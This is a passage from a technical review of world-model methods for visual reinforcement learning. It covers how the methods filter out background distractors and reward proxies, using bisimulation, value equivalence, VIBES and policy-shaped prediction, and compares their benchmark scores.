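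RoboDesk contains a proxy of this kind. Pressing the green button also turns on the small light on the desk. The reward depends on the arm, the button and the screen, but not on this light. Wang and colleagues nevertheless classify the light as reward-relevant, and their model kept it. They didn't disconnect the light from the button, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward head used it.

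IFactor, the method from *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, sorted the same scene differently. It classified the greenness of the screen as irrelevant to reward, although greenness is part of the reward by design. The button always turns the screen green, so once the model knows that the arm is pressing the button, the tint tells it almost nothing more about the reward. Liu, Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the kept state is minimal. But if someone disconnected the button from the television, an agent with this state would have no reason to stop pressing. (It would be only partly wrong, since pressing the button also earns some reward directly.)

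### Proxies that change on their own

A denoised world model should be less affected by a reward proxy that the agent can't influence. For example, a clock in the corner of the image would help to predict reward, because the cheetah starts each episode from rest. TIA's adversary would push the clock into the task state. A denoised world model can put it in $n_t$, where $r^n$ uses it to predict reward without affecting the policy. The noisy-sensor result supports this, because the model discarded a background patch that predicted reward. Unlike the clock, that patch changed the reward, but the correlation available to the reward heads would be similar.

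The clock could still distort $r^k$ if the model attributed to it some of the reward that came from speed. In the earlier linear example, a noisy encoding of the intended feature has a weight of 0.50 on its own, but only 0.16 alongside a proxy with a correlation of 0.9. A policy that maximises 0.16 times the speed still learns to run, but if the reward also included an energy penalty, speed would have too little weight relative to that penalty.

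A common cause can bring an uncontrollable proxy back into the kept part. Suppose wind pushes a sailing boat and moves a flag on the shore. The wind belongs in $k_t$ because it affects the boat. The flag depends on the wind, but $n_t$ can't depend on anything in $k_t$, and a second copy of the wind in $n_t$ would violate the assumption that the two parts are independent. The model therefore has to keep the flag as a proxy for the boat's speed, although the boat and the wind are enough for control. The side-effect part can depend on $k_t$, so it might hold a flag that has no effect on reward, but the main experiments left that part out.

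### Keeping uncontrollable features that matter

*Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) also separates controllable from uncontrollable features, but it doesn't always discard the uncontrollable ones. One branch of its world model receives the agent's actions, another receives none, and a third represents the static background. An inverse model predicts the agent's action from two successive states of the first branch, which encourages that branch to represent the action's effects.

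For driving, the uncontrollable branch doesn't need the agent's actions, so it can predict how other cars will move over the next several steps before the agent chooses them. The policy then combines these predictions with the current controllable state. In tasks where the uncontrollable features are only noise, the policy and the reward head use the controllable branch alone. The designer must know in advance which kind of task it is. The follow-up, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023), makes the same distinction. With moving video backgrounds, Iso-Dream scored 659 on Cheetah Run and DreamerV2 475, averaged over three seeds.

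IFactor avoids this choice by giving the policy all the features it identifies as reward-relevant, whether or not the agent controls them. It also lets the groups influence each other over time, as when a driver cuts into a lane and the surrounding cars react. Liu, Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each learned group corresponds one-to-one to a true group. One assumption is that the images and future rewards together contain enough information to recover all the underlying variables.

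On Reacher with video backgrounds, IFactor scored 963 and the denoised world model scored 544. With camera shake added, IFactor scored 736 and the denoised model 213. These results fit the idea that the denoised model sometimes lost the target, although IFactor's larger latent state may also have helped.

In IFactor, a feature counts as controllable only if an action changes it within one step. In a task where a cart balances a pole, IFactor classified the cart's position as controllable and the pole's angle as uncontrollable, because pushing the cart affects the pole one step later. A method that discarded every feature that is uncontrollable in this sense would discard the pole's angle, which it needs for the task.

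### Using actions to find the agent

A second robot in the background moves independently of the agent, but its movements are hard to predict without knowing its actions. In the AD3 paper, Wang, Wan and colleagues tested a distractor model that received no actions, much like the independent part of a denoised world model, and found that both robots stayed in the task state.

AD3 therefore infers an action for the distractor. An encoder takes the current state, the agent's action and the next state, and produces a short discrete code. A second network predicts the next state from the current state, the agent's action and this code. The code is too small to describe the whole next state, so it mainly captures changes that the agent's action doesn't explain. The distractor model uses the code as its action.

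With a second robot in view, AD3 scored 435 on Walker Run and 99 on Hopper Hop. Dreamer did worse than AD3 in these scenes but better than the other methods, including the denoised world model. Wang, Wan and colleagues suggest that Dreamer beat those methods because it at least retains all the useful information.

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) filters the image before it reaches the encoder. It divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid and uses the previous latent state to set how much of each square passes through. DreamerV3 then reconstructs only the filtered image. To prevent the filter from blocking everything, another network has to predict the agent's action from the change between successive encoded images. On Cheetah Run, the filter learned to focus on the legs.

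Across six tasks with a random background frame at every step, TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 averaged 397. On clean images, DreamerV3 was ahead by 777 to 708. Islam and Huber acknowledge that they equate what matters for control with what matters for the task. None of their tasks has a separate target, as Reacher does. A stationary target doesn't help predict which action the agent has just taken, so the action-prediction loss doesn't train the filter to keep it.

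*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) removes image reconstruction. Its model predicts future latent states and reserves 128 numbers for controllable features and 64 for uncontrollable ones. An adversary discourages the second group from encoding the agent's actions, much as TIA's adversary discourages its distractor state from encoding the reward. With two coloured rectangles moving along the edges of the image, CF-JEPA reached the goal in 48% of Reacher trials, compared with 7% for the model it extends. On clean images, it did worse than that model, at 61% against 86%. CF-JEPA trains without rewards and plans towards a goal image, so these results don't show what a learned reward would depend on.

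### Four groups in a Dreamer 4-style model

CausalDreamer adds a similar separation to a large pretrained world model. Jha and colleagues started from a 350-million-parameter model that follows the design of Dreamer 4. They left unchanged its tokenizer, which compresses each frame into 4,096 numbers. Four small networks each take all 4,096 numbers and produce one group of 1,024.

Besides the reward prediction loss, a second loss trains the four groups to jointly reconstruct the tokenizer's output. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the large transformer to predict the new representation instead of the original.

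CausalDreamer has no separate actor in these tests. It simulates 256 action sequences, each 32 steps long, and adds up the predicted rewards for each. It then samples new sequences similar to the best 32, and runs this process for four rounds in total. Errors in the reward head therefore directly affect which actions the agent chooses.

The scores below run from 0 for random actions to 1 for an expert. Each is an average over several tasks, with 20 episodes per task.

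| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clean tasks from training | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Six altered versions | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Four new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

To check whether extra training explained the improvement, Jha and colleagues fine-tuned the original model for the same number of steps on the same data, but without the four groups. This control scored 0.167 on the clean tasks over its first ten seeds, so extra training alone probably wasn't the reason. They didn't report the control's results on the altered tasks or run significance tests, and CausalDreamer was better on only six of the ten clean tasks.

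On the altered tasks, CausalDreamer did better with both new backgrounds and when a banana replaced the cube it had to push, but worse in all three new mazes.

The background results are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because most of CausalDreamer's advantage was already present with the old backgrounds. On the two tasks involved, catching a ball in a cup and turning an object with a finger, the original model averaged about 0.09 with both the old and new backgrounds. CausalDreamer averaged 0.20 with the old backgrounds and 0.25 with the new ones.

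In the background-change analysis described earlier, 21% of the change on the cup task and 26% on the finger task still reached the reward-relevant groups, although the new background had no effect on the reward. Jha and colleagues didn't test whether information about the reward stays out of the irrelevant groups, or whether the controllable groups capture the effects of the agent's actions.

The planner also uses the transformer's reward head, which has access to all four groups, rather than the reward predictor that shaped the groups. CausalDreamer's planning reward can therefore still depend on background information in the groups labelled irrelevant, whereas a denoised world model trains its policy only on a reward computed from the part it keeps. Jha and colleagues suggest restricting the transformer's reward head to the reward-relevant groups as a next step.

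## Keeping only what predicts reward and the next state

Task-informed abstractions and denoised world models split the latent state into parts and give the policy only some of them. Other methods keep a single latent state and change what it is trained to predict. Most drop image reconstruction, so the latent state no longer has to encode the background, and instead train it to predict the reward and the next latent state.

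### Sufficiency and minimality

A latent state is sufficient if it predicts the reward and the next latent state as well as the agent's full history does. If $H_t$ is that history, meaning all the images up to time $t$ and all the earlier actions, the two conditions are

$$p(r_t\mid H_t,a_t)=p(r_t\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad p(s_{t+1}\mid H_t,s_t,a_t)=p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The second condition covers features that affect only later rewards, such as the cheetah's caught foot. A latent state that records only speed meets the first condition but not the second.

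A sufficient latent state is minimal if it would stop being sufficient as soon as it lost any information.

Suppose a robot is either upright or fallen and earns a reward of 1 for each step it is upright. If it pushes against the ground, its chance of being upright at the next step is 0.9 if it is upright now and 0.2 if it is fallen. If it rests, it is always fallen at the next step. At the start of each episode, a coin flip decides whether the background shows a street by day or by night.

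| What the latent state records | Predicts the reward as well as the history does | Predicts its own next value as well as the history does |
|---|---|---|
| Posture and background | Yes | Yes |
| Posture | Yes | Yes |
| Background | No | Yes |
| Nothing | No | Yes |

A latent state that records both posture and background is sufficient, so sufficiency alone gives no reason to discard the background. Recording only posture is also sufficient, and it is minimal. The reward condition is needed because a latent state that records only the background, or nothing at all, predicts its own next value perfectly.

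A latent state can also record an unpredictable background and still be sufficient. If the background switched between day and night at random, the latent state couldn't predict the next background, but neither could the full history. Excluding the background therefore requires a condition other than sufficiency.

### Bisimulation

Bisimulation treats two situations as the same when they give equal rewards and lead to equivalent situations under every action. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, give the formal version. A grouping of situations is a bisimulation relation if any two situations $i$ and $j$ in the same group satisfy

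$$R(i,a)=R(j,a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(G\mid i,a)=P(G\mid j,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every group $G$, where $P(G\mid i,a)$ is the probability that the next situation belongs to $G$.

In the example, "upright by day" and "upright by night" both give a reward of 1. Both lead to the upright group with probability 0.9 after a push and 0 after a rest. The two fallen situations also match each other in reward and transition probabilities, so grouping by posture is a bisimulation relation. Grouping by background isn't, because "upright by day" and "fallen by day" give different rewards.

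Giving each of the four situations its own group also satisfies the definition, since no group then contains two situations to compare. That grouping corresponds to a latent state that records everything. The useful grouping is the coarsest one that satisfies the definition, which here groups situations by posture alone.

With continuous rewards, a tiny difference is enough to separate two situations. A bisimulation metric therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance, which adds the difference in reward to the discounted distance between the next situations. If the robot always pushes and the discount factor is 0.9, the distance $D$ between upright and fallen satisfies

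$$D = 1 + 0.9\times 0.7\times D,$$

where 0.7 is the difference between the two chances of being upright next. This gives $D\approx 2.7$. The distance between "upright by day" and "upright by night" is zero, however different the images look. An encoder that reproduced these distances exactly would therefore discard the background, which sufficiency alone does not require.

### Value equivalence

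Value equivalence asks less of a model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates,

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big],$$

for a chosen set of policies $\pi$ and functions $v$. Each update combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of the next situation. If the set includes every policy and every function, only a perfect model qualifies, and a perfect model has to get the background right too.

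The follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that the model give each policy its correct value. A model can then get the behaviour of an irrelevant background completely wrong. In the robot example, it could predict that day and night alternate at every step. Grimm and colleagues proved that planning with any model that meets the requirement still produces an optimal policy.

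A model that only has to give the right values for one policy can also get the rewards and next states wrong. Suppose a state has a value of 8 and the discount factor is 0.9. A model in which the state never changes and the agent earns 0.8 per step forever gives the right value, because 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Bisimulation would rule this model out unless the true reward was 0.8 at every step. Requiring the right values for more policies leaves fewer incorrect models of this kind.

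MuZero is a game-playing agent that learns its model by predicting rewards, values and its own policy. Grimm and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in value equivalence.

### Methods that replaced image reconstruction

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), from Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, trains an encoder so that distances between latent states match bisimulation distances. For pairs of stored images, it minimises

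$$\Big(\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\, W_2(\hat P_i,\hat P_j)\Big)^2,$$

where $W_2$ measures how far apart the two predicted distributions over next latent states are. A model-free agent then learns from the encoded images, so the transition model serves only to train the encoder. In a simulated highway task, DBC drove 179 metres on average, while an agent that learned directly from the images drove 123.

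DBC has since done badly on harder tests. It averaged 68 on the Distracting Control Suite, the lowest score in the comparison by Freed and colleagues. They point to a flaw in its loss, which uses the Euclidean distance between next states where the definition calls for the bisimulation distance. Uninformative rewards are another problem. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) notes that many real tasks give rewards that are mostly zero or nearly constant. While an agent has seen only zero rewards, an encoder that maps every image to the same point minimises DBC's loss.

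*DreamerPro* (Deng, Jang and Ahn, 2021) keeps Dreamer's world model but trains it to predict clusters instead of pixels. The model learns a set of prototypes, one per cluster, and trains its latent state to predict which ones each image resembles. A balancing step spreads the images evenly over the prototypes, so the model can't put every image in one cluster. With driving videos in the background, DreamerPro averaged 641 on Reacher Easy over three runs, and Dreamer averaged 82.

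DreamerPro's clusters don't depend on reward, so they could sort images by background. Deng and colleagues multiplied the reward loss by 1,000 in the video tests, which may have helped prevent this, although Dreamer still did poorly with the same weight. DreamerPro also did badly in the Reafferent Control test described earlier. The 2021 preprint reported large gains on clean images, but the abstract of the ICML version claims only similar performance to Dreamer on them.

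Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, limit how much information the latent state can take from the images. In the notation used for Dreamer, their method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \ln p(r_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big)<\epsilon.$$

This loss is Dreamer's without the image term, and the weight on the predictability term is adjusted automatically to meet the limit. A television in the background is hard to predict, so storing what it shows counts against the limit at every step without improving the reward predictions.

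The limit works less well against a fixed background, which counts against it only once per episode. This may partly explain why RePo did badly on Realistic ManiSkill, where the rooms don't change. Zhu and colleagues also found that their encoder could fail in an environment that looked very different, and added a procedure that adapts only the encoder to the new images.

*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) introduced HRSSM, which combines a bisimulation loss with masking. It masks small blocks covering half of each image sequence and trains the latent state from the masked images to match the one from the complete images. Random masking can hide something important, and the team suggests that this is why HRSSM did slightly worse than RePo on a task with a thin pole.

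Sun and colleagues argue that a bisimulation loss alone can leave noise in the latent state, because it relies on a learned transition model that may be wrong. Their numerical example is weak evidence for this. In it, one pair of states nearly satisfies the loss with or without two noise dimensions, but the "distances" are cosine similarities, which are high when states are alike. A stricter test would compare two states that differ only in noise, whose bisimulation distance should be zero.

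In the same paper, HRSSM scored about twice as high as DreamerV3 on ManiSkill's faucet task. This lead disappeared in later tests by Freed and colleagues, where the official version of DreamerV3 did far better.

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) trains the world model to predict value as well as reward, an idea borrowed from MuZero. The model also predicts the action the agent has just taken. Batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals using statistics from each training batch, keeps the latent state from collapsing to a constant. Across 20 control tasks with driving videos in the background, MuDreamer averaged a score of 517, compared with 445 for DreamerPro and 84 for DreamerV3.

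MuDreamer averaged 785 on clean images, but only 629 without value prediction, 648 without action prediction and 505 without either, so predicting the immediate reward wasn't enough to replace reconstruction. In Crafter, a survival game, earlier agents without reconstruction still did worse than Dreamer, according to Hauri and Zenke (2026) in *Dreamer-CDP*. Their agent matched Dreamer there by predicting a continuous, deterministic encoding of the observations.

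### How VIBES works

Freed and colleagues' VIBES, whose latent space was much less organised by background than DreamerV3's, aims directly for sufficiency without estimating bisimulation distances. It trains four networks.

1. The encoder turns the history of images and actions into a latent state $s_t$.
2. The transition model predicts $s_t$ from the previous latent state and action.
3. The reward model predicts $r_t$ from $s_t$ and the current action.
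4. The adversary predicts $s_t$ from all the earlier images, actions and latent states.

The encoder, transition model and reward model maximise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left[\ln\frac{p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{p_{\text{adv}}(s_t\mid s_{<t},x_{<t},a_{<t})}+\ln p(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)\right],$$

while the adversary learns to make its own predictions as accurate as possible, which lowers $\mathcal{L}$.

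The fraction compares two predictions of the same latent state. Suppose the encoder records the cheetah's speed but not its foot's position. The adversary receives the earlier images, which show that the foot has caught, so it predicts the coming loss of speed better than the transition model does. This gap lowers $\mathcal{L}$, and the encoder can close it by recording the foot's position. With a perfect adversary, the first term is at most zero on average. It reaches zero only when the previous latent state contains everything in the history that helps predict the next one, and the transition model fully uses that information.

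The comparison doesn't penalise a distractor, because the transition model and the adversary predict it equally well. If the latent state records a fixed background, both predict it perfectly. If the background changes at random, neither can predict it, since the adversary isn't given the current image.

A bottleneck in the encoder creates the pressure to discard distractors. The encoder outputs a vector of 50 numbers, rescales it to length 1, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number. The reward model receives only this noisy vector, so it can't use the world model's memory to get around the bottleneck.

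The bottleneck is fairly loose. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, the vector can carry at most about $25\ln(1+200)\approx 133$ nats per step, and identifying one of 88 rooms takes only 4.5. But even with this spare capacity, encoding the background room makes the noise blur the robot's position more, because the vector has a fixed length and the room leaves less of it for the robot.

The adversary learns faster than the encoder so that it stays close to the best possible predictor. On Cheetah Run, its advantage over the transition model shrank about fifteenfold but never disappeared. Freed and colleagues also clip the first term so that it can't become positive when the adversary lags behind. Clipping makes training more stable, but their theorems don't cover it.

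### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem applies under four conditions.

- The adversary is optimal.
- Some choice of encoder, transition model and reward model makes both kinds of prediction exact.
- The training data cover all histories and actions.
- The distribution of latent states reveals how likely each group of histories is. This is true of encoders with fixed Gaussian noise, like the one in VIBES.

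Every encoder that maximises $\mathcal{L}$ then groups histories by a bisimulation relation. This relation need not be the coarsest one, and a latent state that records the whole history also induces a bisimulation. Freed and colleagues state that the theory doesn't imply the encoder discards distractors.

VIBES itself can't meet the second condition because the Gaussian noise that creates its bottleneck rules out exact sufficiency. The noise can produce any latent state from any history, although most combinations are extremely unlikely. For the reward predictions to be exact, every history would therefore have to give the same reward.

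A second theorem describes the method as implemented, apart from the clipping:

$$\mathcal{L}=C-\Delta-M.$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $M$ measures how far the transition and reward models fall short of the best predictions possible from the latent state. $\Delta$ is the information about the reward and the next latent state that the history contains but the current latent state lacks. Maximising $\mathcal{L}$ therefore brings the encoder as close to sufficiency as the networks allow. Nobody can measure $\Delta$ directly, and the paper doesn't derive a limit on how much reward an agent loses when $\Delta$ is above zero.

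### Results on the Distracting Control Suite

Freed and colleagues used the suite's easy dynamic setting and tested the agents with videos they had not seen in training. The table shows average scores after 500,000 environment steps. CoRe is an earlier world model that learns to match its predicted latent state to the encoding of the real image. Its scores come from previous work with ten runs, and the other scores come from five runs each.

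| Method | Mean | Cup Catch | Cartpole | Cheetah | Finger | Reacher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 844 | 696 | 489 | 670 | 930 | 574 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 591 | 651 | 454 | 688 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe | 586 | 798 | 499 | 423 | 713 | 340 | 744 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 103 | 339 | 309 | 33 | 332 | 547 |
| DBC | 68 | 99 | 119 | 62 | 10 | 89 | 29 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 593 | 658 | 436 | 469 | 925 | 556 |
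| VIBES with reconstruction | 417 | 144 | 543 | 469 | 347 | 360 | 639 |

VIBES had the highest mean, and its lead over HRSSM was statistically significant (p = 0.022). More than half of that lead came from Reacher, the only task on which the two differed significantly. CoRe was significantly better than VIBES on Walker.

Removing the adversary lowered the mean from 701 to 606. The remaining objective resembles RePo's, since the latent state has to predict the reward and be predictable itself. Freed and colleagues expect the adversary to matter least when the physics is deterministic and the images show everything relevant, because the best possible prediction of the next latent state then has a fixed accuracy and the adversary's term becomes a constant. The simulator is deterministic, but a moving camera or background can hide part of the robot.

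The version that replaces the adversarial term with image reconstruction is a cleaner test of reconstruction than the comparison with DreamerV3, which also has a different architecture. Reconstruction lowered the score most on Cup Catch, where the ball is small, with a drop of 700 points. On Walker, the average score rose, but not significantly.

Reconstruction can still work if the model selects what to reconstruct. StarWM reconstructs the regions its attention module selects. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues report that StarWM and a variant of it were the only methods in their comparison that were robust to both ordinary and shuffled videos.

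VIBES also works without images. On a simulated snake with 100 links, where the input is a list of 401 numbers, it learned faster than DreamerV3 and reached higher scores.

### Why Reacher separates the methods

Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods represent the target in Reacher poorly because they favour features the agent controls, although the target determines the reward. VIBES has to keep whatever predicts the reward, including the positions of both the arm and the target.

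This explanation fits the trouble that task-informed abstractions and denoised world models had with the same task. It also fits MuDreamer's score of 914 on Reacher Easy with video backgrounds, though that benchmark doesn't vary the camera or colours. But it can't be the whole explanation, because DreamerV3 and HRSSM also learn to predict reward and scored only 332 and 598. DreamerV3 has no built-in preference for controllable features either, so its problem is more likely that the target covers few pixels.

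In the ablation without the adversary, VIBES still scored 925, so the adversary isn't needed to solve Reacher. In the ablation with reconstruction, the average fell to 360 and scores varied widely between runs, even though the reward model was still there. Reward prediction seems to preserve the target reliably only when no image loss competes with it.

The latent states that VIBES learned on Reacher also look like a bisimulation. When Freed and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of 20 latent states, they found images with different backgrounds but the same arrangement of arm and target, sometimes rotated around the centre. Rotating the arm and target together changes neither the rewards nor the best movements, so a coarse bisimulation would group the rotated arrangements together.

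### A proxy that the training data never separate from the goal

The experiments above all use distractors. A variant of the robot example shows what the theorem implies for a proxy. If, in training, the background always shows day when the robot is upright and night when it has fallen, only two of the four situations occur.

| Situation | Occurs in training | Group if the encoder uses posture | Group if the encoder uses background |
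|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, day | Yes | A | A |
| Fallen, night | Yes | B | B |
| Upright, night | No | A | B |
| Fallen, day | No | B | A |

On the training data, the two encoders produce identical groups. Both predict a reward of 1 in group A and 0 in group B, and both predict that a push from A leads back to A with probability 0.9. They are equally sufficient and minimal, and they can reach the same value of $\mathcal{L}$. In "fallen, day", however, the encoder that uses background predicts a reward of 1 even though the robot is lying on the ground.

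The theorem doesn't rule out this encoder, because the data violate its third condition. Exact predictions on the training data constrain the encoder only for histories that occur in that data, and "fallen, day" never does. This conclusion is an inference from the theorem's conditions, since Freed and colleagues didn't test VIBES with a proxy.

A few exceptions in the data would favour posture, but only slightly. Suppose the background matches the posture in 99% of training steps and the robot is upright half the time. An encoder that uses the background then has an average squared reward error of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for always predicting the average reward. Switching to posture would reduce the error by at most about 0.01, and possibly less if the encoder captures posture less accurately than the background.

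More exploration can help if the correlation comes from the agent's habits, because unusual actions can produce the missing situations. If the correlation is built into the training environment, as with the lamp, someone has to change the environment.

A stronger claim about DBC has the same gap. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove that a bisimulation grouping keeps exactly the causes of present and future reward, and conclude that the representation will be "robust to spurious correlations". That holds for a bisimulation over all situations, including those where the proxy doesn't accompany the cause, but a learned encoder only approximates the grouping from the situations in its data. Their tests changed backgrounds that had no connection to reward, so the results don't show how DBC handles a proxy.

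Requiring the latent state to predict its own next value gives some protection. Even if a lamp's brightness perfectly tracks the cheetah's speed, predicting the next brightness requires the positions of the legs, so training encourages the encoder to keep them. But the reward model can still read the current speed from the lamp.

Minimality can make a proxy harder to correct later. If a robot's posture and the background always match during training, a minimal latent state doesn't need to record both and may keep only the background. Retraining the reward model alone would then not be enough, as it would be if the latent state still recorded whether the robot was upright. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES discards information that doesn't affect the reward it trained on, and that it has to relearn its latent state when the reward changes.

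## Letting the policy or a person decide what matters

The methods described so far select what to keep based on the reward, what the agent's actions change, or what helps predict the next latent state. Another option is to use the agent's policy, which already responds to some parts of the image more than others. A person or a pretrained model can also mark the important parts, which adds information that the training data may not contain.

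### Weighting pixels by their effect on the action

Hutson and colleagues developed policy-shaped prediction alongside Reafferent Control, the test in which time and the agent's last action determine the background. Policy-shaped prediction is DreamerV3 with a different image loss, computed as follows.

1. The actor's expected action is a list of numbers, such as the cheetah's six torques. The method adds them up to get a single number $a$ and calculates the gradient $\partial a/\partial x_i$, which measures how much $a$ would change if pixel $x_i$ changed slightly.
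2. These gradients are noisy from pixel to pixel. A pretrained model called Segment Anything therefore divides the image into objects, and every pixel gets the average absolute gradient of its object.
3. The method rescales these weights so that they average 1 over the image. It then mixes each weight $W'_i$ with a uniform weight, $W''_i = 0.9\,W'_i + 0.1$.
4. The reconstruction loss multiplies the error on each pixel by $W''_i$.

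The cheetah fills about 17% of the image. If the whole gradient fell on it, each of its pixels would get a weight of about 5.4 and each background pixel 0.1. The background's share of the total weight would drop from 83% to about 8%.

An earlier method, VaGraM, used the gradient of the value instead of the action, though not on images. Hutson and colleagues expected the policy to be more informative. Value might depend mostly on whether the robot has flipped over, while choosing an action can require the distance between a leg and the ground. (Adding up the torques does lose something, because a pixel that raises one torque and lowers another by the same amount gets a gradient of zero.)

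The last component is meant to reduce duplicate information. Dreamer's recurrent state already receives the previous action, but the encoder can also read it from the image, as in Reafferent Control, where the coloured grid partly reveals it. A small network, the adversarial head, is trained to predict the previous action from the encoder's output, while the encoder is trained to make this prediction fail. The idea comes from animals, which use copies of their motor signals to cancel out the sensations their movements cause.

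These additions are used only in training, so the finished agent runs like an ordinary DreamerV3 agent. They slow training from 19 frames per second to 5.

### Scores and ablations

Each score below is an average over three runs, with the standard deviation after it.

| Task | Background | Policy-shaped prediction | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | Plain | 712 ± 32 | 521 ± 136 |
| Cheetah Run | Video | 409 ± 125 | 244 ± 81 |
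| Cheetah Run | Reafferent | 383 ± 24 | 158 ± 46 |
| Hopper Stand | Plain | 866 ± 54 | 867 ± 16 |
| Hopper Stand | Video | 418 ± 119 | 174 ± 161 |
| Hopper Stand | Reafferent | 129 ± 216 | 5 ± 4 |

The Reafferent score on Cheetah Run is almost twice that of the next-best world-model agent. On Hopper Stand, the average comes from one run that scored 378 and two that learned almost nothing, but no other world-model agent had a successful run. The model-free agent DrQv2 still had higher averages on both Reafferent tasks. With ordinary video, task-informed abstractions had a higher average on Cheetah Run and DreamerPro had a higher average on Hopper Stand, but each did poorly on the other task.

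The ablations on Cheetah Run make it hard to credit the policy gradient with the improvement.

| Gradient used for weighting | Averaging within objects | Adversarial head | Plain | Reafferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | Yes | 712 | 383 |
| Policy | Yes | No | 654 | 231 |
| Policy | No | Yes | 742 | 188 |
| None | No | Yes | 674 | 324 |
| Policy | No | No | 418 | 379 |
| Value | No | No | 382 | 446 |
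| None | No | No | 521 | 158 |

The adversarial head alone raises the Reafferent score from 158 to 324, about three-quarters of the full method's gain, without using the policy to decide which pixels matter. This head suits the benchmark unusually well because the background there depends on the last action. Hutson and colleagues didn't run the ablations with ordinary video, where the head should have less to remove, so the policy gradient's contribution there is unknown.

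Combining components can also lower the score. The raw policy gradient and the adversarial head each do well in Reafferent Control, scoring 379 and 324, but together they score only 188 unless the method also averages within objects. Contrary to the team's expectation, the value gradient has the highest Reafferent score, but with a standard deviation of 127, and it has the lowest score on the plain background. With three runs per row, I would not read much into the order of the top few scores.

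Averaging within objects requires reasonably accurate outlines. A smaller and faster segmentation model worked equally well on Cheetah Run, but on Hopper Stand with a video background the score fell from 418 to 187. The team suspected that the small model failed to separate the platform from the grey video behind it. A larger version of the same model raised the score to 465.

### A policy that already relies on a proxy

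Using the policy as a guide is circular. If the cheetah's actor depends on the lamp that brightens with speed, changing the lamp's pixels changes the torques, so the lamp gets a high weight. The latent state then records the lamp more accurately and features the policy doesn't use less accurately. In the earlier linear example, a noisier encoding of the intended feature shifts the reward head's weight towards the proxy. The actor learns from those predicted rewards, which reinforces its dependence on the lamp.

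The uniform weight limits this effect, but only weakly. If the policy responded only to a lamp of ten by ten pixels, each lamp pixel would get a weight of about 37 and each pixel of the cheetah 0.1, a tenth of its weight in ordinary DreamerV3. A real policy is unlikely to be this extreme, because the lamp's brightness doesn't help the actor choose the next torque. That choice depends on the legs, so they should keep a good part of the gradient. The value gradient probably offers less protection, because a critic can estimate value fairly well from the lamp alone.

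Hutson and colleagues added the uniform weight for a related reason. Early in training, the policy is close to random and its gradients carry little information, so a model that reconstructs only what the policy uses may never support a better policy. In their comparison, scores rose faster at first with the uniform weight than without it. But low rewards push a bad policy to change, whereas a policy that relies on a proxy can earn high rewards throughout training and so may not get that push.

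No experiment in the paper tests the objection, because none includes a feature that predicts reward in training and later stops doing so. In the closest experiments, the team changed the Reafferent background after a million steps, or switched the task from Walker Run to Walker Stand. The agents adapted quickly both times, but they were still training and could learn from the new rewards. A test of whether an agent relies on a proxy would break the proxy's connection to reward and measure the agent before any further training.

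One ablation suggests that the policy gradient can be large for pixels that don't matter to the task. On the plain background, weighting by the raw policy gradient lowered the average score from 521 to 418. Hutson and colleagues explain that a policy trained on an unchanging background never learns to tolerate changes in it, so the gradient for background pixels may be large even though they are irrelevant to the task.

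The policy can also create the correlation. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding. An agent that always takes the same route meets the same features at the same points, so it can use them to choose its next action, but only on that route. *Breaking Habits* (2025) calls the resulting shortcuts habits. *Bad Habits* exposes them by forcing the agent off its usual route without changing the goal, for example with ice that makes it slide an extra cell. In policy-shaped prediction, the policy would influence both which experience the agent collects and which parts of that experience the world model reconstructs.

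The circularity does no harm when the aim is to model a particular controller, including its faults. If the controller relies on a lamp that is irrelevant to the task, the world model should still reproduce the lamp. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) covers small patches of the image, measures how much the controller's action changes, and weights the reconstruction loss by that change.

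### Reconstructing only the marked objects

In Segmentation Dreamer, which Kim and colleagues built on DreamerV3, a person chooses which objects matter. During training, these objects are marked in each image by the simulator or by a segmentation model that has learned from one to ten labelled images. The decoder learns to reconstruct only the marked objects and leave everything else blank. The encoder receives the full image, so the agent doesn't need the marks after training.

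Segmentation models sometimes miss part of a robot. The decoder would then learn to draw empty space where a leg should be, and the latent state could stop representing the leg. To prevent this, a second decoder predicts the segmentation model's marks from the latent state, which makes its predictions less prone to momentary omissions. If this decoder marks a pixel as relevant and the segmentation model doesn't, training ignores the error on that pixel. With one labelled image, this correction raised the score on Cheetah Run from 486 to 619 and on Walker Run from 557 to 730.

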